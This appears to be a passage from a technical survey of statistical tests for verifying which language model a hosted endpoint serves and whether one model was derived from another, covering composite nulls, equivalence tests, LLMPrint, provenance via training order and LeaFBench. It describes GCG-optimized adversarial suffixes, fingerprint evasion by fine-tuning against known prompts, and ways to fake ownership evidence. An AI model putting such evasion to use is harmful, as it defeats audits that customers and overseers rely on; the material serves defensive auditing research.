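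Providers use two kinds of caching to save computation. Prefix caching stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt, and the model still generates a new reply. Bruckner found that 13.4% of requests used such a cache and argues that it leaves the output distribution unchanged. That is true in exact arithmetic, but Pape and colleagues found that splitting up the computation changes the rounding. Disabling prefix caching on Ollama raised one model's score on a 198-question science test by seven questions, or 3.54 points. That was at temperature zero, so the effect on one-word answers at temperature 1 is probably negligible. Response caching stores finished replies and reuses them. A test that assumes independent draws counts fifty copies of one stored reply as strong evidence, although they contain no more information than a single reply.

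Finally, a developer may update a model without changing its name. An auditor who still uses reference answers from before the update would fail every provider that has installed it, including the developer. Bruckner recommends refreshing the reference for this reason, but measured stability only over a short period.

### The same model at two providers

Bruckner's survey included a natural experiment on the combined effect of these differences. OpenRouter had sent requests for 31 of the models to more than one provider, which gave 34 pairs of providers serving a model under the same name. Each pair shared at least 15 of the 40 combinations of task and language.

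| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the answers from one deployment | 0.140 |
| Same model name at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

Changing the provider therefore moved the typical fingerprint about a quarter of the way from sampling noise to a different model. But ten of the 34 pairs (29%) were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result, because a pair can pass this threshold and still be closer than most different-model pairs. GPT-4 from Azure and from OpenAI, for example, were 0.392 apart, less than the median for different models. The most extreme pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, was well above that median, at 0.716.

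The ten pairs are still a problem for an auditor whose reference comes from another provider. A threshold at the 5th percentile would accept only 5% of substitutes, but it would reject 29% of these pairs. That would be a very high false-alarm rate if all the providers were honest, which is unknown. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations, and the data can't distinguish these from a substituted model.

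### API-TAIL and the composite null

A composite null reduces these false alarms by accepting several honest configurations. Gao and colleagues (2024) accepted two precisions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) uses 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures and truncation settings, a default system prompt, several penalties, and 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

Their test looks for mixed routing, which they call partial substitution. It relies on a changed setting tending to make all the replies a little more or less surprising, while partial substitution leaves most replies untouched and makes a few very unusual. The endpoint only has to return text, one reply per prompt, and doesn't have to obey the auditor's temperature setting. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, as with the rank-based uniformity test.

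An audit has four steps:

1. Feed each reply to a local copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising it is at temperature T:

   z(T) = Σₜ [ sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T) ] / √( Σₜ σₜ²(T) )

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ is the model's average surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. The test tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z scores of all the replies sum closest to zero. At that temperature, it counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold τ.

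Suppose every token in a 30-token reply comes from three options with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A typical reply uses the least likely option about three times and has a z near 0. A reply that uses the options 15, 5 and 10 times has a z of about 3.4, so it counts as atypical.

The second step is temperature alignment. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor expected, nearly every reply looks slightly too surprising, and fitting a higher temperature brings the whole batch back to the centre. A few replies from a substitute model affect the fitted temperature much less. In one test, replacing 10% of the replies raised it only from 0.498 to 0.567, and many of the substituted replies could still stand out. When Mei and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 instead, the threshold had to allow for every accepted temperature at once, and the test's power fell to zero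 in three of four settings.

To set τ, the auditor simulates honest audits using replies generated locally under each accepted configuration. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that at most 5% of honest audits exceed, then sets τ to the highest of these counts. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, an average of 0.27 out of 200 honest replies would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8, because alignment doesn't remove all the effects of penalties and system prompts.

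Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints for two open models, with replies capped at 30 or 400 tokens. The table gives results for 200 requests. A substitute model answered 10% of them. It was either the previous release of Qwen or another model in the Gemma family.

| Claimed model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 3.5% | 33% |
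| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B, long | 6.9% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the two power figures for Qwen to 62% and 93%. If the substitute answered only 5% of 200 requests, those figures fell to 9% and 19%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

These are good results for partial substitution. With the same accepted configurations, adapted versions of the rank-based uniformity test and Model Equality Testing had no power on short replies when 10% came from the substitute. Accepting more configurations as honest raises the threshold for any test, and a test that averages over a whole batch can easily miss 20 unusual replies.

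Differences in how providers serve a model also affect how easily a substitute escapes detection. Mei and colleagues detected the older Qwen 98% of the time when one provider's copy answered a quarter of 200 long-reply requests, but only 7% of the time when the replies came from the developer's own platform. Increasing the number of requests to 400 didn't help in the second case.

The low false-alarm rates depend on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues classified endpoints using the providers' documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody verified the weights. They analysed ten other endpoints separately because those used a 4-bit format called FP4, documented their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The Qwen endpoint with its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even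 though the accepted configurations included a default system prompt. Five FP4 endpoints for Gemma passed nearly every audit with short replies but failed between 2% and 53% of audits with long ones.

A composite null protects an honest provider only if the test's designers included that provider's configuration. Mei and colleagues had found in an earlier study that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty, which discourages the model from reusing words. When they removed penalties from the accepted configurations, the developer's own endpoint failed 26.9% of audits with short replies.

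### Is an undisclosed quantized copy a false alarm?

Researchers disagree about whether a test should flag a quantized copy. Cai and colleagues treat quantization as a form of substitution, and Zhu and colleagues include it among the threats their rank test should detect. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity as its family and number of weights, so a 4-bit copy counts as the same model. The IRIS paper calls quantization a borderline case. API-TAIL accepts one 4-bit format as legitimate but puts providers that use FP4 in a separate group.

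The case for strict equality is that customers should get the model that the reference represents. A 4-bit copy is cheaper to run, and a provider who doesn't disclose it keeps the saving. Small average differences can also hide larger ones on particular tasks. *The name is not the model* argues more broadly that safety depends on the entire served system, including its prompts, filters and sampling settings. Under strict equality, the auditor also doesn't have to choose how much difference to allow.

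But requiring exact equality is too strict when providers run different software, and with enough replies such a test would reject almost every provider. Pape and colleagues found that switching the inference engine alone changed one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety rules) by 8.9 percentage points. This supports the claim that serving details matter for safety, but it also means that a strict auditor would have to fail providers for choosing a different engine, which few customers would regard as a substitution.

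The most sensible standard for a quantized copy is the precision the provider declared, so a rejection is a true finding only if the copy falls short of that precision. The case is harder when the provider declares nothing. The auditor can compare the endpoint with local copies at several precisions and report which ones fit, but collecting more replies can't establish whether the customer was entitled to 16 bits, because that depends on the terms of the sale.

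### Reversing the null hypothesis

A tolerance can be built into the test itself. Where an equality test starts by assuming a match, an equivalence test assumes that the endpoint is too different until the data show that it is close enough. If D is the distance between the two output distributions and δ is the largest acceptable distance, the hypotheses are

H₀: D(P, Q) ≥ δ

H₁: D(P, Q) < δ

An endpoint now passes when the test rejects the null. A false positive is therefore a pass for an endpoint whose true distance is δ or more, and the significance level limits how often that happens. An auditor can no longer pass every provider by collecting very little data, because a small sample can't show that the distance is below δ.

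Suppose the reference model answers "7" 60% of the time, and the auditor will accept any rate between 55% and 65%. To test this at the 5% level, the auditor would usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the endpoint's rate and pass the endpoint if the whole interval lies inside those limits. If 30 of 50 replies are "7", the interval runs from about 49% to 71%, so the endpoint doesn't pass, even though its observed rate matches the reference model's. If 240 of 400 replies are "7", the interval is 56% to 64%, and the endpoint passes.

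The two kinds of test can give opposite results on the same data. If 5,850 of 10,000 replies are "7", an equality test rejects the endpoint with a p-value of about 0.002. The equivalence test passes it because the interval of 57.7% to 59.3% is well inside the limits. The difference is real but too small to matter to the auditor.

API-TAIL's composite null allows for some serving variation, but it isn't an equivalence test, because an endpoint still passes whenever the evidence against it is too weak. Turning a fingerprint distance into an equivalence test takes more than a new threshold, because shuffling the labels only shows how large the measured distance gets when the two sources are identical. The auditor needs to know how small the measured distance can be when the true distance is δ. Many distance estimates are also too high in small samples. Bruckner's median of 0.140 between two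 halves of one deployment's answers comes largely from sampling, since the true distance should be close to zero if the deployment didn't change.

The hardest part is choosing δ. Setting δ at Bruckner's median distance between providers would exclude about half of the provider pairs. Setting it at the 5th percentile of distances between different models would admit 24 of the 34 provider pairs, but also one in 20 pairs of different models. An auditor who used that limit would have to compare the endpoint separately with the most likely substitutes.

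## How do tests decide that one model was built from another?

In most derivation tests, one model counts as built from another if their answers are more similar than those of unrelated models. This can go wrong because separately trained models are sometimes more alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy. One test avoids this problem by checking for traces of the order of the source model's training data, but it requires a record of that order.

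A derivation test has to ignore changes that an equality test should detect. Gao and colleagues' equality test often detected even light fine-tuning. That sensitivity helps a customer, but if a test for copying had it, anyone could avoid detection by briefly fine-tuning the copied model. A derivation test needs features that survive fine-tuning, quantization and merging (combining the weights of several models) but don't also appear in a model trained from scratch on much the same text.

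### Queries for one source, or the same queries for all models

Shao and colleagues divide black-box methods into untargeted and targeted ones, based on their queries. Untargeted methods, such as LLMmap, send every model the same questions and compare the answers. Targeted methods start from one source model and search for prompts that make it give an unusual answer. The source model's owner then counts how often a suspect gives the same answer. Prompts made for one source don't help find the descendants of another, and swapping the source and the suspect can change the result.

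The search usually uses an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts with a meaningless string of tokens and repeatedly swaps single tokens for others that make the source model more likely to give the chosen answer. GCG needs the source model's weights, which the owner has, but the suspect model only has to return text.

Targeted queries are slow to make. In Shao and colleagues' timing test on four Qwen models, LLMmap took 78 seconds, while TRAP, a targeted method from 2024 that makes the source model reply with a chosen number, took about three hours.

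### LLMPrint

LLMPrint, the targeted method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu et al., ACL 2026), uses 300 prompts and records which of two words the source model is more likely to produce after each one.

Every prompt starts with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a 20-token suffix. The owner draws two words from one category, such as "tiger" and "wolf", and uses GCG to find a suffix that minimizes

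L = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α |z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z⁺)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the source's logits for the two words as the first token of its reply, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term rewards a preference for the first word. The second term keeps that preference small, so that the prompt stays near the point where the source would switch words. That point should differ from model to model. The third term applies if the other tokens together outweigh the first word. Without it, a little fine-tuning could easily make the model answer with a third word.

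The source's 300 preferences form a string of bits. If the suspect's endpoint returns token probabilities, the owner reads the suspect's preferences directly from them. If it returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts the first words, which takes 30,000 queries in total. A suspect that answers "tiger" 31 times and "wolf" 12 times prefers "tiger". The score is the share of the 300 bits on which source and suspect agree.

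Hu and colleagues set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean score of 13 models that don't descend from the source, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Falcon. If the scores of unrelated models follow a normal distribution, 5% of them should exceed the threshold. Because 13 models give only a rough estimate of the mean and spread, the expected false-positive rate is closer to 7%.

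Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five source models and 693 variants, of which 463 had further training and 230 were quantized. The negatives for each source were the variants of the other four. These are the text-only results:

| Source model | Further-trained derivatives found | Quantized derivatives found | False-positive rate (further-trained, quantized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% of 90 | 83.3% of 24 | 0%, 0% |
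| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 89.3% of 103 | 98.4% of 64 | 0%, 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% of 48 | 81.2% of 69 | 1.5%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 96.1% of 102 | 88.9% of 63 | 0%, 0% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 86.7% of 120 | 90.0% of 10 | 0%, 0% |

These are strong results, and the false-positive rates are well below what the threshold allows. The highest rate, for Qwen3 8B, is about six errors in 415 negatives. The variants of DeepSeek's model are the closest relatives of Qwen3 8B among those negatives, because DeepSeek's model is built on an older Qwen model. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the errors were among these variants.

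As published, the scoring rule counts a tie as a preference for the first word, even if neither word ever appeared. The reported distances suggest that the code does something else. Derivatives disagreed with their source on about 40% of the bits and unrelated models on 86%, whereas tossing a coin would give about 50%. The code may count a mismatch whenever the suspect produces neither word, which would explain the 86%. This would also explain why sending each prompt 200 times instead of 100 raised the false-positive rate to 9.3%, since more attempts give an unrelated model more chances to produce one of the words.

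### What LLMPrint misses

Hu and colleagues think most of the missed derivatives went undetected because later training had damaged them. They compared each missed model with its source on three standard benchmarks and recorded its largest drop in score. For models derived from Mistral, these largest drops averaged 22 percentage points, so those models had lost much of their source's ability.

The explanation is less convincing for the other sources, where the average drop was between 6 and 9 points. Hu and colleagues also don't give the drops for derivatives that LLMPrint did find. If those lost 6 points too, damage would not explain the misses. The analysis leaves out quantized models, although LLMPrint missed nearly a fifth of the quantized copies of Qwen3 8B.

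LLMPrint also found 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B. But it works only while its prompts stay secret. When an attacker who knew the prompts and word pairs trained the suspect models to prefer the other word in each pair, LLMPrint found none of the derivatives. When the attacker knew only the general method and had to guess the prompts, LLMPrint still found 96.7% of the derivatives it had caught before.

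### Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, from August 2026, uses multiple-choice questions, which makes it easy to check whether two answers match. For each question, the owner picks an answer that the source is unlikely to give, then uses GCG to find added text that makes the source choose it. The suspect's target accuracy is the share of these private prompts on which it gives the recorded answer:

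TA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{suspect's answer to prompt i = target i}

Unreadable replies count as misses.

The owner keeps a prompt only if the added text has a large enough effect on the source model. The effect is the smaller of two numbers, the log-odds of the target answer with the added text and the negative of its log-odds without that text. If the minimum effect is 2, the source must give the target answer at most 12% of the time without the added text and at least 88% of the time with it. The highest possible minimum isn't best, because prompts with very large effects also start to work on independently trained models.

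Across four model families, the method's average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, and 0.793 for TRAP. ZeroPrint's AUC is only about 0.72 on LeaFBench, a public benchmark of altered models, so the 0.986 may be partly due to an easier set of models.

### Comparing agreement with control models

Nikolić and colleagues' provenance test doesn't require access to any model's weights. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect model agrees with its candidate parent no more often than with each control model, and it compares the agreement rates with a z-test.

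Suppose a suspect model's first token matches its candidate parent's on 45% of prompts and the closest control model's on 40%. With 250 prompts, the p-value is about 0.13, so the test finds no descent. With 1,000 prompts it is 0.012, and with 3,000 it is about 0.00004. These p-values account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for the possibility that the suspect resembles the candidate parent without being built from it.

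More prompts can make the findings less reliable. Nikolić and colleagues tested 383 derivatives of small models, each with fewer than a billion weights. Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of findings that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts made the test sensitive to small similarities, some of which had nothing to do with descent. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90% of derivatives on this benchmark and another with larger models, and 90 to 95% of its findings on them were correct.

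The results also depend on the controls. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of findings were correct on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on the small models, some of which are specialized for medicine or programming.

Even sensible controls may not prevent a false match when the suspect is a separately trained sibling. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried the comparison on two Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for studying how models learn. EleutherAI trained both from scratch, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts. A fine-tuned copy of the first model agreed with it on only 77.1%, and the closest of Nikolić and colleagues' controls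 on 64.5%. The test would have classified the sibling as a derivative, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Because the sibling scored higher than the fine-tuned copy, no cut-off could accept the copy and reject the sibling.

This was a hard case, because the prompts came from text that both models had been trained on and none of the controls was a Pythia model. But an owner looking for copies of a commercial model may well face a rival model trained on similar data and have no suitable control.

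*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely relatives instead of one verdict. It repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is significantly more similar to the suspect model than expected, adds that candidate to the set, and stops when no candidate passes. The set contains every true relative with at least a chosen probability, but the guarantee doesn't rule out unrelated models in the set.

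### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a model's predictions reflect the order of the owner's training data, rather than whether the two models are similar. A language model keeps faint traces of everything it trained on, and later examples leave somewhat stronger traces. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so chance determines which examples come late. A model built from the owner's should assign slightly higher probability to the late examples than to the early ones.

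The null hypothesis is that the suspect is statistically independent of the owner's shuffled training run. The test statistic is

φ = ρ( log P(xᵢ) − log P₀(xᵢ), tᵢ )

where xᵢ is a training example, tᵢ is its position in the training run, P is the probability the suspect gives it, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. P₀ comes from a reference model known to be independent of the run. Subtracting its value removes much of the variation that arises because some texts are easier to predict than others.

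The p-value is exact because the training data was shuffled. If the suspect model has no connection to the training run, the real order is one of many equally likely orders, so the owner can run a permutation test that reshuffles the training positions instead of replies. The test's false-positive rate is exact regardless of the training text or how similar the two models are, and the owner doesn't need a representative set of unrelated models to set a threshold.

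The test gives the right answer for the two Pythia siblings. The second model's p-value is 0.96 when tested against the first model's training order and about 10⁻²³ when tested against its own.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another set of research models with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they were small and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. EleutherAI describes one Pythia model as trained on the data without duplicates, but the model showed no trace of that dataset's training order and a very strong trace (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) of the order used for the full collection.

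These results used the suspect's token probabilities. If an endpoint returns only text, the owner can send the start of a training example and check whether the first token of the reply matches the next token in the example. With one reply to each of three million such prompts, the p-value for OLMo 7B was 0.00016. This test compared the original model with its own training order, so fine-tuned copies would probably need more queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a large test with token probabilities would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices.

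Even an exact p-value doesn't prove that one model was built from another. EleutherAI trained several sizes of Pythia on the same data in the same order, and four of them, from 1.4 to 12 billion weights, show strong traces of that order, although none was built from another. The null hypothesis of independence is false for these models, so rejecting it is correct, but concluding that one descends from another would be wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by shuffling the data differently for each model. A model trained on the source's replies also isn't independent of the source's training run, although it inherits no weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't test whether the trace survives that kind of copying.

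### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built the LeaFBench benchmark to compare derivation tests on the same models. Its 149 instances descend from seven base models: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. The instances cover 13 categories, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging, system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents. Thirteen of the models serve as sources, and a test has to judge each source against every instance, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

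Only 65 of the 149 instances have distinct weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models (versions trained to follow requests) run with different prompts and settings. Some "derivatives" are therefore the source checkpoint itself in another configuration, which should be easier to recognize than a fine-tuned copy.

Methods that read the weights did almost perfectly, with AUCs of up to 0.995. The methods that use only replies did much worse:

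| Method | AUC | Derivatives found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Average embedding of the replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

TRAP has the best AUC but finds the fewest derivatives at the strict threshold that an accusation of copying would require. Overall accuracy is even less informative than AUC because at least 85% of the pairs are negatives. Labeling every pair "not derived" would therefore be more accurate than LLMmap's 84.4%.

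The tests were least accurate when the copy's weights had been changed. On fine-tuned copies, Model Equality Testing, which is meant to detect such changes, had an AUC of 0.505, about the same as guessing. The reply-based methods also did worse when the source was a base model, probably because instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. TRAP's AUC was 0.504 with the base version of Qwen2.5 14B as the source and 0.889 with the instruction-tuned version.

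### SetPrint's gains on LeaFBench

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is now the best method that needs no training and uses only models' replies. It compares how two models' answers change when the same typing errors appear in a question, on the idea that a derivative should react to a particular error much as its source does.

SetPrint uses four coding questions and makes four versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. It collects ten replies to every version and to the original, or 200 per model, and averages their embeddings. Subtracting the original's average from a version's average gives the change rᵢ, which SetPrint scales to length 1. The score is

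τ = (1/16) Σᵢ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

where S is the source, T is the suspect, and r̄ is a model's average change over all 16 versions. Subtracting the average matters because some reactions are common to most models. If any typing error makes both models write shorter answers, for example, that is poor evidence of descent. What remains is each model's reaction to particular errors.

SetPrint raised the AUC on LeaFBench from ZeroPrint's 0.72 to 0.776. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still found only 40.3% of derivatives, compared with 36.6% for ZeroPrint in its authors' tests and 32.0% when Han and colleagues ran it. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's 16 changes, so that the test compared reactions to different errors, the AUC fell to 0.494, which is about chance.

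LeaFBench's negative pairs include separately trained siblings. It counts Qwen2.5 7B and 14B as separate lineages, as it does Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The Qwen models are the closer siblings, since the two Llamas are a generation apart. By the published list of models, pairs across the two Qwen lineages make up 90 of the roughly 1,660 negative pairs. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would make about 16 errors overall, and if all of them fell on the Qwen pairs, the rate for those pairs would be about 18%. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report a separate figure for siblings, so the benchmark can't yet show whether a test that does well on average would give a false positive on a close competitor.

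### False ownership claims

An owner who chooses the queries after seeing the suspect's answers can make an unrelated model look like a copy. Suppose two unrelated models answer 1,000 four-option questions and agree on a quarter of them by chance. The owner could pick 50 of the 250 matching questions and present them as a fingerprint with 100% agreement. If the owner had fixed 50 questions before seeing any of the suspect's answers, the chance of 25 or more matches would be about 0.01%.

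An owner could abuse other choices in similar ways. They could lower the threshold after seeing the score, leave the most similar models out of the controls, or keep collecting replies until the suspect passes the threshold. LLMPrint's false-positive rate of 9.3% with 200 samples per prompt shows that the number of repetitions can matter too. An owner who tests dozens of suspects and reports only the closest match also overstates the evidence.

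The remedy is for the owner to set the whole procedure before querying the suspect model, including the prompts, expected answers, number of repetitions, scoring rule, controls and threshold. The owner can keep the prompts secret by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that contains them. When the owner later reveals the file to a court or an independent examiner, they can recompute the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. If the suspect model was already available when the owner chose the prompts, however, the owner may have tried them on it privately.

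Choosing informative prompts is legitimate if the choice doesn't depend on the suspect's answers. Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 by keeping those on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed most. The selected prompts aren't independent random draws, so the test loses its theoretical guarantee, but accuracy hardly changed in their experiments.

Queries fixed in advance can still fail to tell models apart. If every prompt ended with an instruction to ignore the question and answer B, almost any model would match the owner's, however early the owner had published the hash. An examiner should therefore run the same prompts on independently trained models that the owner didn't choose, preferably including some from the suspect's developer and some trained on similar data. The threshold for a match has to be high enough that those models fall below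 it.

The test based on training order can be faked in a different way. A dishonest owner could measure how well the suspect model predicts each training example, sort the examples by that measure and present the result as the original order. The correlation would be almost perfect and the p-value tiny. The p-value is exact only if the order came from a random shuffle independent of the suspect, so an owner who may want to use this test should publish a hash of the order when training begins.

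## Why are models from the same family or vendor confused most often?

Models from the same family or vendor are easy to confuse because they tend to share weights, a tokenizer or training data, all of which affect the answers recorded in a fingerprint. Large families also have many entries in a typical database, so a wrong match is often another model from the same family.

The resemblance leads to false matches in a database search, missed substitutions in an equality test and false findings in a derivation test.

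### How much harder relatives are to tell apart

When Gao and colleagues tried their equality test on swaps among 13 models from 2024, it missed only swaps within the Llama family. Its power was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B against Llama 3.1 70B, and 76% for Llama 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B.

Classifiers built to identify which model wrote a single answer have the same difficulty. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained such a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested newer models with a simpler classifier that uses the wording, grammar, layout and meaning of each answer.

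| Study and measure | Different families | One family |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: power at the 5% level | 100% | 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Sun and colleagues: accuracy between two models | 96.1% to 99.9% | 63.1% to 85.5% for sizes of Qwen2.5 |
| Sun and colleagues: accuracy among four models | 96.3% | 59.8% for sizes of Qwen2.5 |
| Modarres and colleagues: accuracy | 81.4% among eight models (guessing: 12.5%) | 61.4% to 72.1% between two Llama models (guessing: 50%) |

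The 61.4% figure is for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the same pair that Gao and colleagues' test failed to tell apart a quarter of the time. An auditor can make up for this weak evidence by collecting more answers. If each answer independently points to the right model 61.4% of the time, a majority vote over about 50 answers will be right 95% of the time.

LLMmap, the database search with eight questions, identified 41 of its 42 models at least 90% of the time. It identified the other, Llama 3 70B, about 85% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues attribute most of its misidentifications to closely related models such as Smaug, which Abacus AI made by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B.

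When Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on ten newly added models, accuracy was 81.4% for the five with relatives among the original 42 and 82.0% for the five without. Having relatives in the database affected which wrong name LLMmap gave, but not noticeably how often it was wrong. The researchers suggest that learning from similar models helped the network, but having more similar signatures to choose between offset this. Ten models are too few to measure either effect. The two Llama models did worst of the five with relatives, at 74.6% and 79.2%, and Qwen2.5 3B did best of all ten, at 88.5%.

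### One checkpoint under several names

Tests cannot distinguish some catalogue entries because they are the same model. Bruckner notes that aggregators routinely list the same weights as a rolling "latest" version, a dated version, a free tier, and variants with different reasoning settings or serving speeds. Bruckner removed these duplicates before comparing models.

If two names lead to the same checkpoint in the same configuration, no method can choose the intended name more than half the time on average. A database that keeps both names will record the wrong choices as false matches, although they are only differences in labelling. An equality test will also pass either one in place of the other. That result is correct because the customer received the same model, though it may look like a missed substitution.

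### Inherited weights

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and light training changes them only a little. Modarres and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and then applied between 5% and 100% of the add-on's effect. The more they applied, the easier it became to distinguish the adapted model from the original. But versions of Llama at neighbouring strengths stayed nearly indistinguishable, so a classifier that sees only a single answer may have little chance of distinguishing a developer's successive small updates.

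The effect of fine-tuning on a fingerprint also depends on the questions. Pasquini and colleagues compared five derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. The version with refusals removed had the closest fingerprint, because it answered most of LLMmap's questions as the original did. UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data, was the most distant. It named OpenAI as its developer, whereas the Llama models consistently named Meta or Llama, and it worded its refusals differently.

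Because a derivative inherits its parent's weights, a database search can mistake it for the parent, especially if the derivative isn't in the database. For the same reason, a lightly tuned copy can pass an equality test. A derivation test correctly links the related models, but similarity is symmetric, so the score doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

A model's descent is much easier to recognise with access to its internals, which an outsider who sees only text doesn't have. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, which describe how a model's internal activity changes when it processes a harmful request. This method traced all 76 derivatives in its test to the correct base family out of six, while the vectors of eight independently trained models had almost nothing in common.

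### A shared tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it, and developers often use the same tokenizer for several models. Bruckner lists the tokenizer among the influences on one-word answers because it determines how each candidate word breaks into tokens. Its effect is clearest in checks that use only the number of input tokens an endpoint reports.

Chen's *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) sent 30 texts to pairs of endpoints and subtracted one endpoint's token count from the other's. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every text, so a constant difference is compatible with a shared tokenizer. Each pair's score was the share of texts that had the most common difference. Gemma 4 26B and 31B scored 1.00, the maximum, and so did Ministral 3B and 8B. If a provider sold the larger model of either pair but served the smaller one, this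 check would not detect the substitution.

Different counts don't rule out a family connection either. In Chen's first 12 pairs, all six from the same family scored at least 0.79 and all six from different families scored at most 0.53, so Chen set the threshold at 0.725. Chen then tested it on 12 more pairs, but only six returned enough data. Four of those six were same-family pairs, and two of the four scored below the threshold. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43. Chen concludes that matching counts show a shared tokenizer and request format, not shared descent.

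### Shared pretraining data

Models trained on the same text learn to continue it in similar ways, even if they start from different random weights. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that they mostly clustered by family rather than size, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. Earlier, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues found in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) that LLaMA models of different sizes used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in much the same proportions.

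Models that share a brand name aren't always similar. Gao and colleagues found that a preview of GPT-4 was not especially close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and McGovern and colleagues found marked differences among the models of the BigScience research project. In Modarres and colleagues' tests, two generations of a family were often easier to tell apart than two sizes from one generation. This fits the explanation based on training data, which developers usually change between generations.

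Members of a family also share later training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The two Pythia siblings in Kuditipudi and colleagues' study isolate it better because they had no post-training, yet a similarity-based test would still wrongly find that one was derived from the other.

Competing developers also train on much of the same web text. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B 81.7% of the time, and the instruction-tuned versions 97.8% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an owner should expect more accidental resemblance between different vendors' base models than between their instruction-tuned ones.

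### Shared post-training data and refusal style

Post-training teaches a model how to answer people, including how to format a reply and how to refuse, and can affect its answers more than the original weights do. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B 96.8% of the time, although the instruction-tuned version was built from the base.

Conversely, their next experiment shows that models from different companies can become hard to tell apart. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The models shared no weights, so the common training data must have caused most of the new resemblance.

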